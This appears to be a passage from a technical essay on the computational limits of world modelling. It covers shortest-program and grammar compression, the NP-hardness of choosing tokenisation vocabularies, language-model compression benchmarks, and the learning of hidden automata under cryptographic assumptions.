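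Van Rooij and colleagues are more convincing when they attack the idea that human-level AI is inevitable. Past progress doesn't guarantee that training on more data will reach any given level, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved that it will. But van Rooij and colleagues ask too much in demanding that anyone who calls it inevitable have a tractable procedure that provably finds human-like AI whenever it exists. People often have good reason to expect a search to succeed without a proof that their method always works. A forecast about AI is an empirical claim about one case, and evidence about that case, such as measured trends in what trained systems can do, can support it well or badly.

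## Compressing text: shortest programs, grammars and token vocabularies

Text is the largest record of what people do, say and know, so compressing it is a fairly concrete way to pose the world-modelling problem. The goal is to minimise L(M) + L(x | M), the length of the model M plus the length of the text x when encoded using M. The difficulty depends on which kinds of model are allowed. If any computer program may serve as a model, no algorithm can find the best one. If models are restricted to grammars or token vocabularies, the best one is computable but NP-hard to find. Practical compressors still do well on ordinary text, and for token vocabularies researchers have measured how close they come to the optimum.

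### The shortest program that prints a text

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. It covers both terms of the description length, because the program has to contain the model and whatever else it needs to reproduce x. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter, because a program in one language also runs in another with an interpreter in front of it.

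A million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can calculate them, but a million coin flips almost certainly don't, because few strings have a program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. For k = 20, that is fewer than one string in a million.

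No algorithm computes K(x) for every x. Suppose one did, and it was 10,000 bits long. A larger program could use it to check all strings in order of length and print the first whose complexity is above a million bits. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. The larger program needs the original 10,000 bits and perhaps another 1,000 for the loop. So a program of 11,000 bits would print a string that no program of up to a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the original algorithm were longer, a higher target would give the same contradiction.

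Gregory Chaitin showed that this also limits what can be proved. Suppose a program lists every proof from the usual axioms of mathematics until it finds one that a particular string has complexity above a million bits, then prints that string. The program is much shorter than a million bits, so any string it prints must have complexity below that. If the axioms prove nothing false, the program therefore never finds such a proof. Someone who compresses a file can measure the length of the result, but beyond a fairly modest length, nobody can prove from these axioms that no shorter description exists.

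Upper bounds on K(x) are easier to find. One can run all programs shorter than x in parallel and keep the shortest that has printed x so far. Its length eventually reaches K(x), but nobody can tell when, because a shorter program may still be running. A time limit makes the problem computable, and Hirahara's theorem concerns a related time-limited problem in which the program has to predict labels. But if modern cryptography is sound, no fast method can find the short, fast programs that generate pseudorandom data.

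### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search procedure that is in one sense as fast as any can be. It works for any problem whose solutions are quick to check, including the problem of finding a program that prints x. The procedure runs all programs at once, giving each program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time. The programs are encoded so that these shares add up to at most one. The procedure checks each output and stops at the first correct solution. If some program of ℓ bits produces a solution in t steps, including the check, the search takes at most about 2^ℓ × t steps.

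The factor 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so if P equals NP, Levin's search already finds a satisfying guest list in polynomial time whenever one exists, though nobody knows which of the programs it runs would find the list. The search is optimal if we ignore constant factors, as complexity theorists usually do.

The constant makes it useless in practice. A 100-bit program is only about a dozen typed characters long, and the 2¹⁰⁰ steps it adds would take the exascale machine 40,000 years. For a 1,000-bit program, or 125 characters, the factor is about 10³⁰¹. Serious text compressors are hundreds of thousands of characters long.

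The search returns a program that prints x and makes ℓ + log₂ t roughly as small as possible, rather than the shortest program that prints x. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time, so a slightly longer program is found first if it runs much faster. Taking running time into account makes the search computable, unlike the search for the shortest program, but it still takes exponential time in the length of the program it finds.

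### The smallest grammar

A grammar is a more modest format. It consists of rules that replace one symbol with a sequence of symbols, and for compression the rules have to generate exactly one string. Its size is the total number of symbols on the right-hand sides of the rules. For "abcabcabcabc", a single rule that spells out the whole string has size 12. Other rules can exploit the repetition:

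- S → AcAcAcAc and A → ab have size 8 + 2 = 10.
- S → AAAA and A → abc have size 4 + 3 = 7.
- S → BB, B → AA and A → abc have size 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so the extra rule gains nothing.

No grammar for this string can have a size below 7. Each rule can multiply the length of the string by at most the length of the rule's right-hand side, so the string is no longer than the product of these lengths. If the lengths add up to 6 or less, their product is at most 3 × 3 = 9, which is less than the string's length of 12.

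In *Approximating the Smallest Grammar*, Panigrahy and shelat (2002) give the example "a rose is a rose is a rose". The string has 26 characters, including spaces, but a grammar of size 14 can generate it, using one rule for "a rose" and another that adds " is " to it. They call the size of the smallest grammar an "efficiently computable variant of Kolmogorov complexity", but only approximations to that size can be efficiently computable, since finding the smallest grammar is NP-hard.

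Moses Charikar and colleagues proved in 2005 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a grammar less than 8569/8568 times the size of the smallest. This does not rule out an algorithm that always comes within 0.02% of the smallest size, but known algorithms guarantee far less. *Theoretical Analysis of Byte-Pair Encoding* (Kozma and Voderholzer, 2024) gives the best known ratio as O(log n), meaning at most a constant times the logarithm of the text's length. For a billion characters, log₂ n is about 30. The best achievable ratio may lie anywhere between these bounds, and lowering the upper bound looks hard. Panigrahy and shelat point out that a ratio growing more slowly than log n / log log n would require progress on an old problem in algebra, essentially how to calculate a list of powers with as few multiplications as possible.

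The best-known compression methods do not come close to this logarithmic guarantee. Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel published one of them, LZ78, in 1978. It cuts the text from left to right into phrases, each made of the longest earlier phrase that matches the upcoming text plus one more character. It cuts "abcabcabcabc" into a, b, c, ab, ca, bc and abc. A grammar with one rule per phrase, plus a starting rule that lists the seven phrases, has size 18, which is larger than the original 12-character string.

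LZ78 does worse on long repetitive texts. A grammar of size 40 can generate the letter a repeated 1,048,576 times, using twenty rules that each double the previous one. LZ78's phrases grow by only one letter at a time (a, aa, aaa and so on), so it needs 1,448 of them. *The smallest grammar problem revisited* (Bannai, Hirayama and colleagues, 2019) closed the gap that Charikar and colleagues had left between their upper and lower bounds for LZ78. In the worst case, the ratio of LZ78's grammar size to the smallest possible grows as (n/log n)^(2/3) for a text of n characters. For a million characters that is over 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

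### Why Lempel-Ziv is also optimal

Textbooks on information theory nonetheless call LZ78 optimal for text from a stationary and ergodic source. This is a random source whose statistics don't change over time and could all be learned from one long enough sample. Its entropy rate h is the smallest average number of bits per character that any lossless code can achieve in the long run. For every such source, LZ78's average number of bits per character approaches h as the text gets longer, even though the algorithm starts with no information about the source.

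This is consistent with the bad ratio, because the two theorems compare LZ78 with different things. In the example with the million a's, each phrase takes about 11 bits, so the whole string takes about 16,000 bits, or 0.016 bits per character. The entropy rate of a source that only ever emits a's is zero, and the number of bits per character keeps falling towards zero as the string grows. By that measure LZ78 does nearly as well as possible, though its output is still far larger than the grammar with 40 symbols.

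LZ78 can produce a grammar much larger than the smallest one only when the text contains almost no information per character. With a fixed alphabet, LZ78 splits a text of n characters into at most a constant multiple of n/log n phrases. If h, the average information per character, is positive, a typical text contains about hn bits. A grammar of size g takes about g log g bits to write down, so no grammar for such a text can be much smaller than hn/log n. LZ78's grammar is therefore larger than the smallest one by at most a constant factor that depends on h.

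Human writing is not exactly a stationary source, since topics and styles change. Even if it were, the theorem doesn't give the length of text LZ78 needs to get close to the limit. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. A variant of LZ78 called lzwg compresses it to about 284 million bytes, and the best program on the list to about 107 million. So a method proven optimal in the limit can still produce output about 2.7 times as large as another's after a billion bytes. The gap comes from inductive bias, since LZ78 assumes only that phrases recur, while the best programs also use patterns in grammar, topic and layout.

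### Choosing a vocabulary for a language model

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are common words, pieces of words and single characters. Before training, developers choose a vocabulary of tokens and a method for splitting text into them. Shorter sequences take less computation to train on and run, and they correlate to some extent with better performance. A natural goal is therefore to choose K tokens to add to the single characters so that the training text takes as few tokens as possible.

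Nearly all developers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage introduced in 1994 as a compression method. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, replaces every occurrence with a new symbol, and repeats this until it has made K merges. Kozma and Voderholzer show how it can go wrong on "aabaaaba" with three merges:

| Merges made | Byte-pair encoding | Best possible sequence |
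|---|---|---|
| 0 | aabaaaba (8 symbols) | aabaaaba (8 symbols) |
| 1 | aa → X gives XbXaba (6) | ab → X gives aXaaXa (6) |
| 2 | Xb → Y gives YXaba (5) | aX → Y gives YaYa (4) |
| 3 | YX → Z gives Zaba (4) | Ya → Z gives ZZ (2) |

At the start, merging any one of aa, ab or ba would save two symbols. BPE breaks the tie by taking the pair that comes first, which is aa. After that merge, no pair occurs more than once, so each further merge saves only one symbol. Merging ab first would instead leave a pair that occurs twice, and merging that pair would leave another that occurs twice.

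Apart from ties, BPE can also fall short of the optimum because it always picks the merge that saves the most symbols at that step. Tempus, Whittington and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations*, give an example with the six strings abc, abd, abe, bc, bd and be, and a budget of three merges. BPE starts with ab, which saves three symbols. The next two merges save only one each, for a total of five. Choosing bc, bd and be would save two each, for a total of six.

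### Why the best vocabulary is NP-hard to find

Whittington, Bachmann and Pimentel (2024) proved in *Tokenisation is NP-Complete* that it is NP-complete to decide whether some vocabulary with K new tokens compresses a dataset to a given number of tokens. Their result covers direct tokenisation, where one can choose any list of tokens, and bottom-up tokenisation, where one chooses a sequence of merges, as BPE does. The problem is in NP because one can quickly check a proposed vocabulary by cutting each string into as few of the vocabulary's tokens as possible and adding up the total.

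To prove NP-hardness, they start from conditions that each offer two alternatives. Finding the largest number of these that can hold together is NP-hard, unlike deciding whether all of them can. Consider the condition "Ana comes, or Ben stays home" at a dinner party. Each guest gets two special characters, one for coming and one for staying home. Written with a separator, the condition becomes a string of five characters:

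• Ana-comes • Ben-stays •

The budget allows one new token per guest. Additional strings, each repeated many times, ensure that the best vocabulary contains either "• Ana-comes •" or "• Ana-stays •", and likewise for every other guest, so choosing a vocabulary amounts to choosing a guest list. If Ana is coming, her token replaces three symbols with one, and the string shrinks from five symbols to three. If Ben also stays home, his token would fit too, but both tokens need the middle separator, so only one can be used and the string still takes three symbols. Each condition therefore saves two symbols if at least one of its alternatives holds, and none otherwise. The vocabulary that compresses best gives the guest list that satisfies the most conditions.

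This proof needs new characters for every guest, while computers store text using only 256 different bytes. Kastreva, Whittington and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenisation over Bounded Alphabets is Hard*, proved that direct and merge-based tokenisation both remain NP-complete with an alphabet of only two characters, and that polynomial-time algorithms cannot come arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P = NP. Direct tokenisation is NP-complete even with a single character, when strings and tokens differ only in length. For merge-based tokenisation of such strings, an earlier proof for one version used strings so long that only their lengths could be stated. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), in *Pair-Merge Tokenisation Is Hard to Approximate on Binary Strings and Strongly NP-Hard*, gave a proof that still works when the dataset contains the strings in full.

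### What byte-pair encoding guarantees

Kozma and Voderholzer proved that BPE always achieves at least a third of the largest possible saving, where the saving is the number of symbols that the merges remove. They also found inputs on which it achieves no more than about 43% of that saving. Their simple method EvenOdd guarantees half, so it has a better worst case than BPE. However, they present EvenOdd only as a proof of concept and expect BPE to compress typical texts better.

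A guarantee about the saving can also allow a tokenised text much longer than the optimum. Kastreva and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-character text that an optimal tokeniser reduces to 100 tokens and another reduces to 200. The savings are 900 and 800, a ratio of 1.125, but the second text is twice as long as the first. The remaining length determines how much computation it takes to run a model, and BPE has no constant-factor guarantee for this measure. If the best vocabulary shrinks a million characters to one token, a method that achieves a third of the saving may leave about 667,000 tokens.

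No other fast method can guarantee a length within a constant factor of the shortest possible either, unless P = NP. Kastreva, Whittington and colleagues (2026) proved this for two-character alphabets in *Tokenisation is not in APX*. It also holds when minimising the number of bits needed to encode the tokens according to their frequencies, which is closer to description length than a token count is.

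For direct tokenisation, the proof starts from the NP-complete question of whether K pieces are enough to spell all the words in a given list. It replaces each letter with R different long binary blocks. If K pieces are enough, their binary versions spell the whole dataset with at most T tokens, where T is the number of letters in the original list. If not, every vocabulary needs more than R tokens, because it has to cut a block at each of the R positions. R can be made any number of times larger than T, so an algorithm with any fixed approximation ratio would answer the original question.

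The construction rules out even a ratio of N^0.99 on a dataset of N characters. Using every character as its own token already achieves a ratio of at most N, so in the worst case no polynomial-time method can guarantee much better results than not compressing at all.

### How close real vocabularies are to the best

Kastreva and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that their results "say little about the natural-language datasets" that developers use, which don't consist of encoded guest lists or word puzzles. Finding out how well BPE does on those datasets requires a per-instance bound, which is a limit, calculated for one particular dataset, on how far BPE's result is from the optimum. Tempus and colleagues used linear programming to calculate such bounds.

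Tempus and colleagues represent the text as a road with a junction between every two characters. Each possible token is a shortcut over the characters it covers, and the number of steps from one end to the other is the number of tokens in the compressed text. The budget allows K different tokens. Normally a token is either in the vocabulary or not, which makes the problem NP-hard. The relaxed version allows half a token, or a tenth of one, as long as the fractions add up to at most K, and a fast algorithm can solve it. Every ordinary vocabulary within the budget is also a permitted solution to the relaxed problem, so the relaxed optimum is a lower bound on the number of tokens that any such vocabulary can achieve.

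The linear program for their dataset of 593,920 documents had about 106 million variables and took 3 to 15 minutes to solve, depending on the vocabulary size. They also rounded the fractions to get real vocabularies. The table gives the excess over the lower bound for BPE and for the best of their own vocabularies.

| Vocabulary size | Byte-pair encoding | Best rounded vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 3.3% | 0.9% |
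| 16,384 | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 32,768 | 1.3% | 0.07% |
| 65,536 | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 131,072 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 262,144 | 0.2% | 0%, within numerical error |

BPE is a greedy method with no useful worst-case guarantee for length, yet at the larger vocabulary sizes no method could shorten this dataset by another 1%. Tempus and colleagues first divided the text into words, numbers and punctuation, as developers commonly do, and their bounds cover only tokens that stay within these pieces. Longer tokens that cross the boundaries might compress better. The bounds also apply to the text used to choose the vocabulary, not to new text.

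Almost every language model starts with the NP-hard step of choosing a token vocabulary, but closing the remaining gap between BPE and the optimum has little effect on the model. With 32,768 tokens, the smallest models that Tempus and colleagues trained needed 0.8536 bits per byte to encode new text with BPE and 0.8525 with a nearly optimal vocabulary, so an exact solution would reduce the bits needed by about a tenth of a percent. Results on reasoning and common-sense questions were mixed. BPE's vocabularies also changed less when the researchers repeated the process on a different sample of documents.

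### From prediction to compression

A vocabulary captures only which strings of characters are common. Most of the regularity in text is in how words follow each other, and a model that predicts the next token can use this regularity to compress the text with arithmetic coding.

Suppose a model gives the word "the" a probability of 1/2 at the start of a text. After "the" it gives "cat" a probability of 1/4, and after "the cat" it gives "sat" a probability of 1/8. The encoder begins with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first words in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the half that belongs to "the", then the quarter of that half that belongs to "cat", then the eighth of that quarter that belongs to "sat". The remaining interval is 1/64 wide. Naming a number inside it takes about log₂ 64 = 6 bits, plus a bit or so of overhead for the entire text. The decoder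 runs the same model, divides the interval the same way and at each step picks the word whose part contains the number.

For a text of n tokens, the length of the code is approximately

−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and a token with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about ten. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a 2026 paper on compression with language models, notes that the amount of compression depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions. Developers train language models by minimising this same number of bits, averaged over the training text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) therefore concludes that ordinary training already maximises compression. Arithmetic coding dates from 1976, but by 2023 predictors were good enough to make the mathematics interesting.

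### Counting the size of the model

The sum above covers only L(x | M). Without L(M), compression is trivial, because a "model" that contains the whole text can predict every word with certainty and compress the text to nothing. Large language models come close to this. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which is 140 times the size of enwik9, and its training data probably included Wikipedia.

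Tsai (2026) tested existing language models as compressors without further training. On enwik9, the compressed text was about 8.5% of the original size, or about 18% with the model included. Tsai calls 18% a new state of the art for this adjusted measure, but that can only be true among methods that use pretrained language models, because more than 50 programs on Mahoney's list do better.

Counting the entire model against one file can also be too harsh, since the same weights work for any number of other texts. A program by Tacconelli (2026) compresses enwik8, the first tenth of enwik9, to 11.74% of its size, not counting about 500 megabytes of weights. The conventional program cmix compresses it to 14.6%. If that difference held for other texts, the space saved would exceed the size of the weights after about 17 gigabytes of text. Tacconelli's program did even better on a document that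 appeared after the model's training data ended, compressing it to 0.72 bits per byte. This is only one document, but it is some evidence that memorised text doesn't explain the whole gain.

The best program on Mahoney's list, nncp, avoids sending weights altogether. It starts with an untrained transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and trains it on the text while compressing. The decompressor starts with the same untrained network and repeats the training on the text it has recovered so far. The model at the end is large, but its description is just the training program plus text that the decompressor already has. The price is time, because the decompressor has to do all the training again. Mahoney's totals for enwik9, as of March 2026, include the decompressor:

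| Program | Method | Total size, million bytes | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | Lempel-Ziv | 322.6 | 2 minutes |
| lzwg | variant of LZ78 | 284.4 | 2 minutes |
| xz | Lempel-Ziv, long memory | 197.4 | 1.6 hours |
| glza | grammar | 161.7 | 3.3 hours |
| cmix | mixture of many predictors | 108.2 | 7 days |
| nncp | transformer | 107.3 | 3 days |

The times come from different computers, so only the large differences between them matter. The grammar program is not guaranteed to find a grammar close to the smallest, but it compresses much better than the Lempel-Ziv programs. The programs that predict each character from its context compress much better still.

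### Records and their limits

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter funds a prize for compressing the same file because he thinks compressing well is closely related to acting intelligently. The record is 110,793,128 bytes, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix. The prize has stricter rules than Mahoney's list. Entries have to run in about 50 hours with less than 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor, and the size of the compressor counts too.

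The winning size was 116,673,681 bytes in 2019 and fell by only 5% over the next five years, while language models improved greatly. The prize is therefore a poor measure of progress in modelling text, because its limits exclude the systems that improved most. Contestants compete to save tiny amounts of space. *cmix-obias* (2026), a later entry that builds on fx2-cmix, includes a small pretrained network with 23,002 bytes of weights.

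The rules also let contestants tune their programs to enwik9, even if the programs then fail on every other file. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent entries overfit to this file and doubts that a better score means more intelligence. A new text for each round would be a better test.

Nobody knows how much smaller enwik9 could get. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that written English contains about one bit of information per character. Mahoney (2006) used this figure in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* when he set up the contest's forerunner. The nncp result is 0.86 bits per byte, but the comparison is loose because enwik9 contains a lot of links and formatting, which are easier to predict than prose. A linear program can certify that less than 1% remains to be gained with token vocabularies, but Chaitin's argument rules out any such certificate for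 programs in general near the current record. No proof from the usual axioms of mathematics can show that enwik9 needs more than a million bits, or 125,000 bytes.

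## Recovering a hidden machine from its behaviour

Unlike a compressor, which describes one record that is already complete, a world model also has to predict what comes next, including how people would respond to things that haven't happened yet. We can pose this problem by treating the world as a machine with hidden states. The learner has to work out how the machine behaves from its inputs and outputs. The difficulty depends on what form the answer must take, and even more on whether the learner can experiment or only watch.

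### Finite automata

The simplest such machine is a finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. Each state outputs either yes or no, and an observer sees the output but not the state.

A hall lamp with a push button is an automaton with two states, off and on. It has two inputs, p for pressing the button and w for waiting a minute. Pressing changes the state and waiting doesn't. If the lamp is initially off, it is on after every input sequence with an odd number of presses.

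Suppose a record shows the lamp on after p and ppp, and off after pp, w and pwp. A seven-state machine can fit this record by memorising it, with one state for each recorded sequence and each beginning of one: nothing, p, pp, ppp, w, pw and pwp. But it doesn't predict whether the lamp will be on after pppp. The two-state machine also fits, but a one-state machine can't, because it would have only one output. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a record is a restricted version of finding its shortest description.

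### The smallest machine that fits the data

E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that this problem is NP-hard. Pitt and Warmuth (1993), in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial*, credit Dana Angluin with showing that it is NP-hard even to determine whether two states are enough. Her result requires letting the number of input symbols grow. With two symbols and a fixed starting state, there are only 64 two-state machines, so one could try them all.

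The problem is hard because the record has gaps. If the record covers every input sequence up to some length, a known method finds the smallest automaton in time polynomial in the record's size. Angluin showed that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fraction of the sequences is missing. Complete records are also enormous, since with just two input symbols there are more than two million sequences of up to 20 steps.

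Even finding a fairly small automaton is hard. Pitt and Warmuth proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee fewer than nᵏ states for any constant k, where n is the number of states in the smallest automaton that fits the record. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2014) shows that, under the same assumption, no such algorithm can guarantee an automaton within a factor of N^0.99 of the smallest, or any similar power slightly below N, where N is the size of the record. Memorising the record already achieves a factor of about N, so, as with token vocabularies, the best possible worst-case guarantee is hardly better than making no attempt to find a small solution.

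However, as with Hirahara's datasets, a good predictor doesn't have to be small. It doesn't have to be an automaton either. Pitt and Warmuth point out that their theorem shows only that a fast learner would sometimes have to return a very large automaton, not that automata are unlearnable.

Changing the form of the answer can make an NP-hard learning problem easy. Suppose a shop opens if it is a weekday and dry, or if it is a holiday and the ferry is running. Finding a rule of this form, with two alternatives that each combine several facts, is NP-hard in general. But the same rule can also be written as four conditions that must all hold:

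- weekday or holiday
- weekday or ferry
- dry or holiday
- dry or ferry

A learner can list every "this or that" condition and cross out each one that was false on some day when the shop was open. With 100 yes-or-no facts about each day, there are about 20,000 conditions, which the learner can check quickly. After enough examples, the remaining conditions make a good predictor. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, use this kind of case to argue that a learning problem remains unresolved until someone solves it or proves it hard whatever form the answer takes.

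### Learning by asking questions

In 1987 Angluin published L*, an algorithm that finds the smallest automaton exactly, in polynomial time, if it can ask two kinds of questions. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describe both. In a membership query, the learner chooses an input sequence and sees the machine's output. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete automaton, and a teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a sequence on which the proposal is wrong.

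Consider a fan with one button that cycles through off, slow and fast. The learner can hear from the next room whether the fan is running, but not how fast. L* proceeds as follows:

1. It tries no presses, and the fan is silent. It tries one press, and the fan runs. So the machine has at least two states.
2. It tries two presses. The fan runs, which sounds the same as after one press. L* proposes a machine with two states, in which the first press starts the fan and further presses do nothing.
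3. The teacher rejects this, because the fan is silent after three presses.
4. L* adds three presses to its table and finds a conflict. One press and two presses had seemed to lead to the same state, but another press leaves the fan running in the first case and stops it in the second. L* therefore adds "one more press" as an experiment to try after every sequence.

The table now looks like this:

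| Presses so far | Fan now | After one more press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | silent | running |
| 1 | running | running |
| 2 | running | silent |
| 3 | silent | running |

The rows for zero and three presses match, so L* treats them as the same state. That leaves three different rows, and L* proposes a cycle of three states, which the teacher confirms. If the machine had more buttons, L* would also try each button from each known state and add a state whenever the resulting row was new.

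L* needs few proposals because each counterexample adds at least one distinct row to the table, and the table never has more distinct rows than the real machine has states. Two rows differ only when the same experiment gave different results, so different rows always mean different states. A machine with 1,000 states therefore takes at most 1,000 proposals. The number of membership queries is polynomial in the number of states, the number of input symbols and the length of the longest counterexample. This doesn't contradict Gold's result, because L* chooses which data to collect and can fill the gaps that make his problem hard.

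The real world has no teacher to confirm a complete model, but Kearns and Valiant note that random examples can take the teacher's place. A proposed machine that is wrong at least 1% of the time has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing 1,000 random tests, so the learner's final machine is probably nearly right on typical inputs. L* also has to restart the machine before every question, which is rarely possible with people. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later found methods that avoid restarts by using input sequences whose outputs reveal which state the machine has reached.

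A more serious limitation is the number of states. A machine that keeps track of 100 independent yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is useless for it. Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, showed that if certain codes are secure, no fast algorithm can predict all such machines, even if it can choose its experiments. Their hard cases include several automata running side by side, where the learner sees only whether all of them answer yes.

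### Watching without experimenting

Kearns and Valiant studied learners that see only random examples. The learner could output any fast program of polynomial size, and it only had to predict slightly better than chance. They proved that a fast learner for automata, even under these loose requirements, would break RSA, a widely used encryption method.

A small example of RSA uses the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. Alice publishes the number 33 and the exponent 3. To send her the number 4, Bob raises it to the third power, which gives 64, and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. Alice has used the two primes to calculate a secret exponent, 7. She raises 31 to the seventh power, takes the remainder after division by 33, and gets 4. The primes used in practice have hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the secret exponent from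 the published numbers.

Eve, who is listening in, can make as many practice examples as she likes. She encrypts 4 and gets 31, and encrypts 5 and gets 26, so she knows that 31 comes from an even number and 26 from an odd one. She gives many such pairs to the learner, which predicts from an encrypted number whether the original was odd or even. If the learner is right noticeably more than half the time, an earlier theorem shows how she can use it to recover whole messages.

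The rule Eve is trying to learn is simple for anyone who has the secret exponent. Kearns and Valiant made it even simpler by adding to each example the encrypted number's square, the square of that, and so on, so that decryption only requires multiplying the right ones together. They then used a result by Pitt and Warmuth to turn the rule into a prediction problem for automata of polynomial size. So there is an automaton of reasonable size that predicts perfectly, and Eve has enough examples to identify it in principle, but she can't find it in a feasible amount of time.

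L* doesn't help Eve, because a membership query would mean asking Alice to decrypt a message of Eve's choice. If RSA is secure, automata are easy to learn when the learner can experiment by asking questions, but infeasible to learn from random examples alone. The assumption applies only to ordinary computers, since a large quantum computer could break RSA.

### Secret keys and pseudorandom data

Encryption rests on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is thought to be one. Nobody has proved that any exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. But one-way functions might not exist even if P differs from NP, because NP-hardness is only about the worst case. *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) notes that researchers have found algorithms that are fast on average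 for a great many NP-complete problems.

A one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret key into a long output that no feasible observer can tell apart from coin flips. The construction is simplest when the function f rearranges the strings of each length. The generator starts with the key and applies f repeatedly, outputting at each step one bit that is as hard to guess as the entire input to f. Johan Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby showed that a more complicated construction works for any one-way function.

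Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit key into a million bits. The key and the generator's program together form a very short description of the output, and anyone who has both can predict every bit with certainty. Without the key, a feasible learner can hardly do better than guessing. Trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys would take the exascale machine about 4 × 10⁵¹ years, even if it could test a key in one step. So although a perfect model exists, no feasible learner can come close to its accuracy.

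Being able to experiment doesn't always help, either. One-way functions can also be used to build pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to an observer without the key. Even after choosing many inputs and seeing their outputs, that observer learns nothing useful about the outputs for new inputs.

### Prediction if there were no one-way functions

Impagliazzo and Levin also found that one-way functions, which cryptography depends on, are the only obstacle of this kind. If none exist, near-optimal prediction is feasible on average for every source that a fast program can simulate.

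Their argument uses an idea that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. A general-purpose computer runs a sequence of coin flips as a program for T steps, and M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. Comparing M(x0) with M(x1) gives a prediction for the bit that follows x. Solomonoff's version had no time limit, which makes its probabilities uncomputable.

M predicts well because it includes every fast source. If a program of ℓ bits generates the data, the coin flips spell out that program with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M gives any string x at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that the true source gives it. In terms of code length, M needs at most ℓ bits more than a predictor that knows the source, in total over the entire sequence, however long it is. This is as good as choosing the best fast model and using L(M) bits to describe it.

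M(x) is hard to calculate because there are 2^T sequences of coin flips to consider. If there are no one-way functions, a fast method can work backwards from a typical output to coin flips that produce it. Impagliazzo and Levin use that method to estimate how common such coin flips are. They take a sample of random-looking sequences and search it for one that produces x. If one sequence in 1,000 produces x, a sample of 8 will usually contain none, while a sample of 8,000 will usually contain at least one. The size of the smallest sample in which the search succeeds therefore gives a rough estimate of M(x), usually within a factor of eight. A more careful version can make the estimate as accurate as desired.

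The guarantee holds only on average, so the method for working backwards may fail on a small share of outputs. A source with an ℓ-bit program may account for only a 2^(−ℓ) share of the outputs, so all of the failures could fall on that source. Making failures rare enough to prevent this can take time that grows exponentially with ℓ, much like the constant in Levin's search. The guarantee is therefore most useful for sources that combine a short program with random choices, such as a generator with a randomly chosen key.

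Impagliazzo and Levin only sketched this part of their work and left the details to a later paper. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, developed it into a general framework for building learning algorithms. Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which typical NP problems are hard but one-way functions don't exist, so people have neither fast algorithms nor secure codes. Hirahara and Nanashima show that people there would still have strong learning algorithms, including one that can follow a source whose behaviour keeps changing, without knowing in advance how the source works.

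Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass showed in 2020 that one-way functions exist exactly when a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute on average. This ties cryptography to the problem of finding short descriptions. *On White-Box Learning and Public-Key Encryption* (Liu, Mazor and Pass, 2024) studies a learner that is given the code of a program that generates the examples but must still find a fast rule that predicts their labels. The paper links the hardness of this task to public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages.

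Stronger learners are possible under a stronger assumption. Hirahara and Nanashima proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025) that if NP problems are easy on average, a fast algorithm can extrapolate sequences from any randomised program that runs fast. The algorithm splits the sequence in two and uses one part as advice for predicting how the other continues. This result leads to learners that work in the worst case, not only for typical sources. Few theorists expect the assumption to hold, because it would make secure encryption impossible.

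### Why standard methods are unlikely to prove prediction NP-hard

These results show that prediction is as hard as breaking codes, but not that it is NP-hard. Finding the smallest automaton is NP-hard, and so is Hirahara's problem of finding a short program. But if the learner may return any fast program, nobody has derived the hardness of learning from P ≠ NP alone. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao explain in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* (2008) why the usual kinds of proof are unlikely to succeed.

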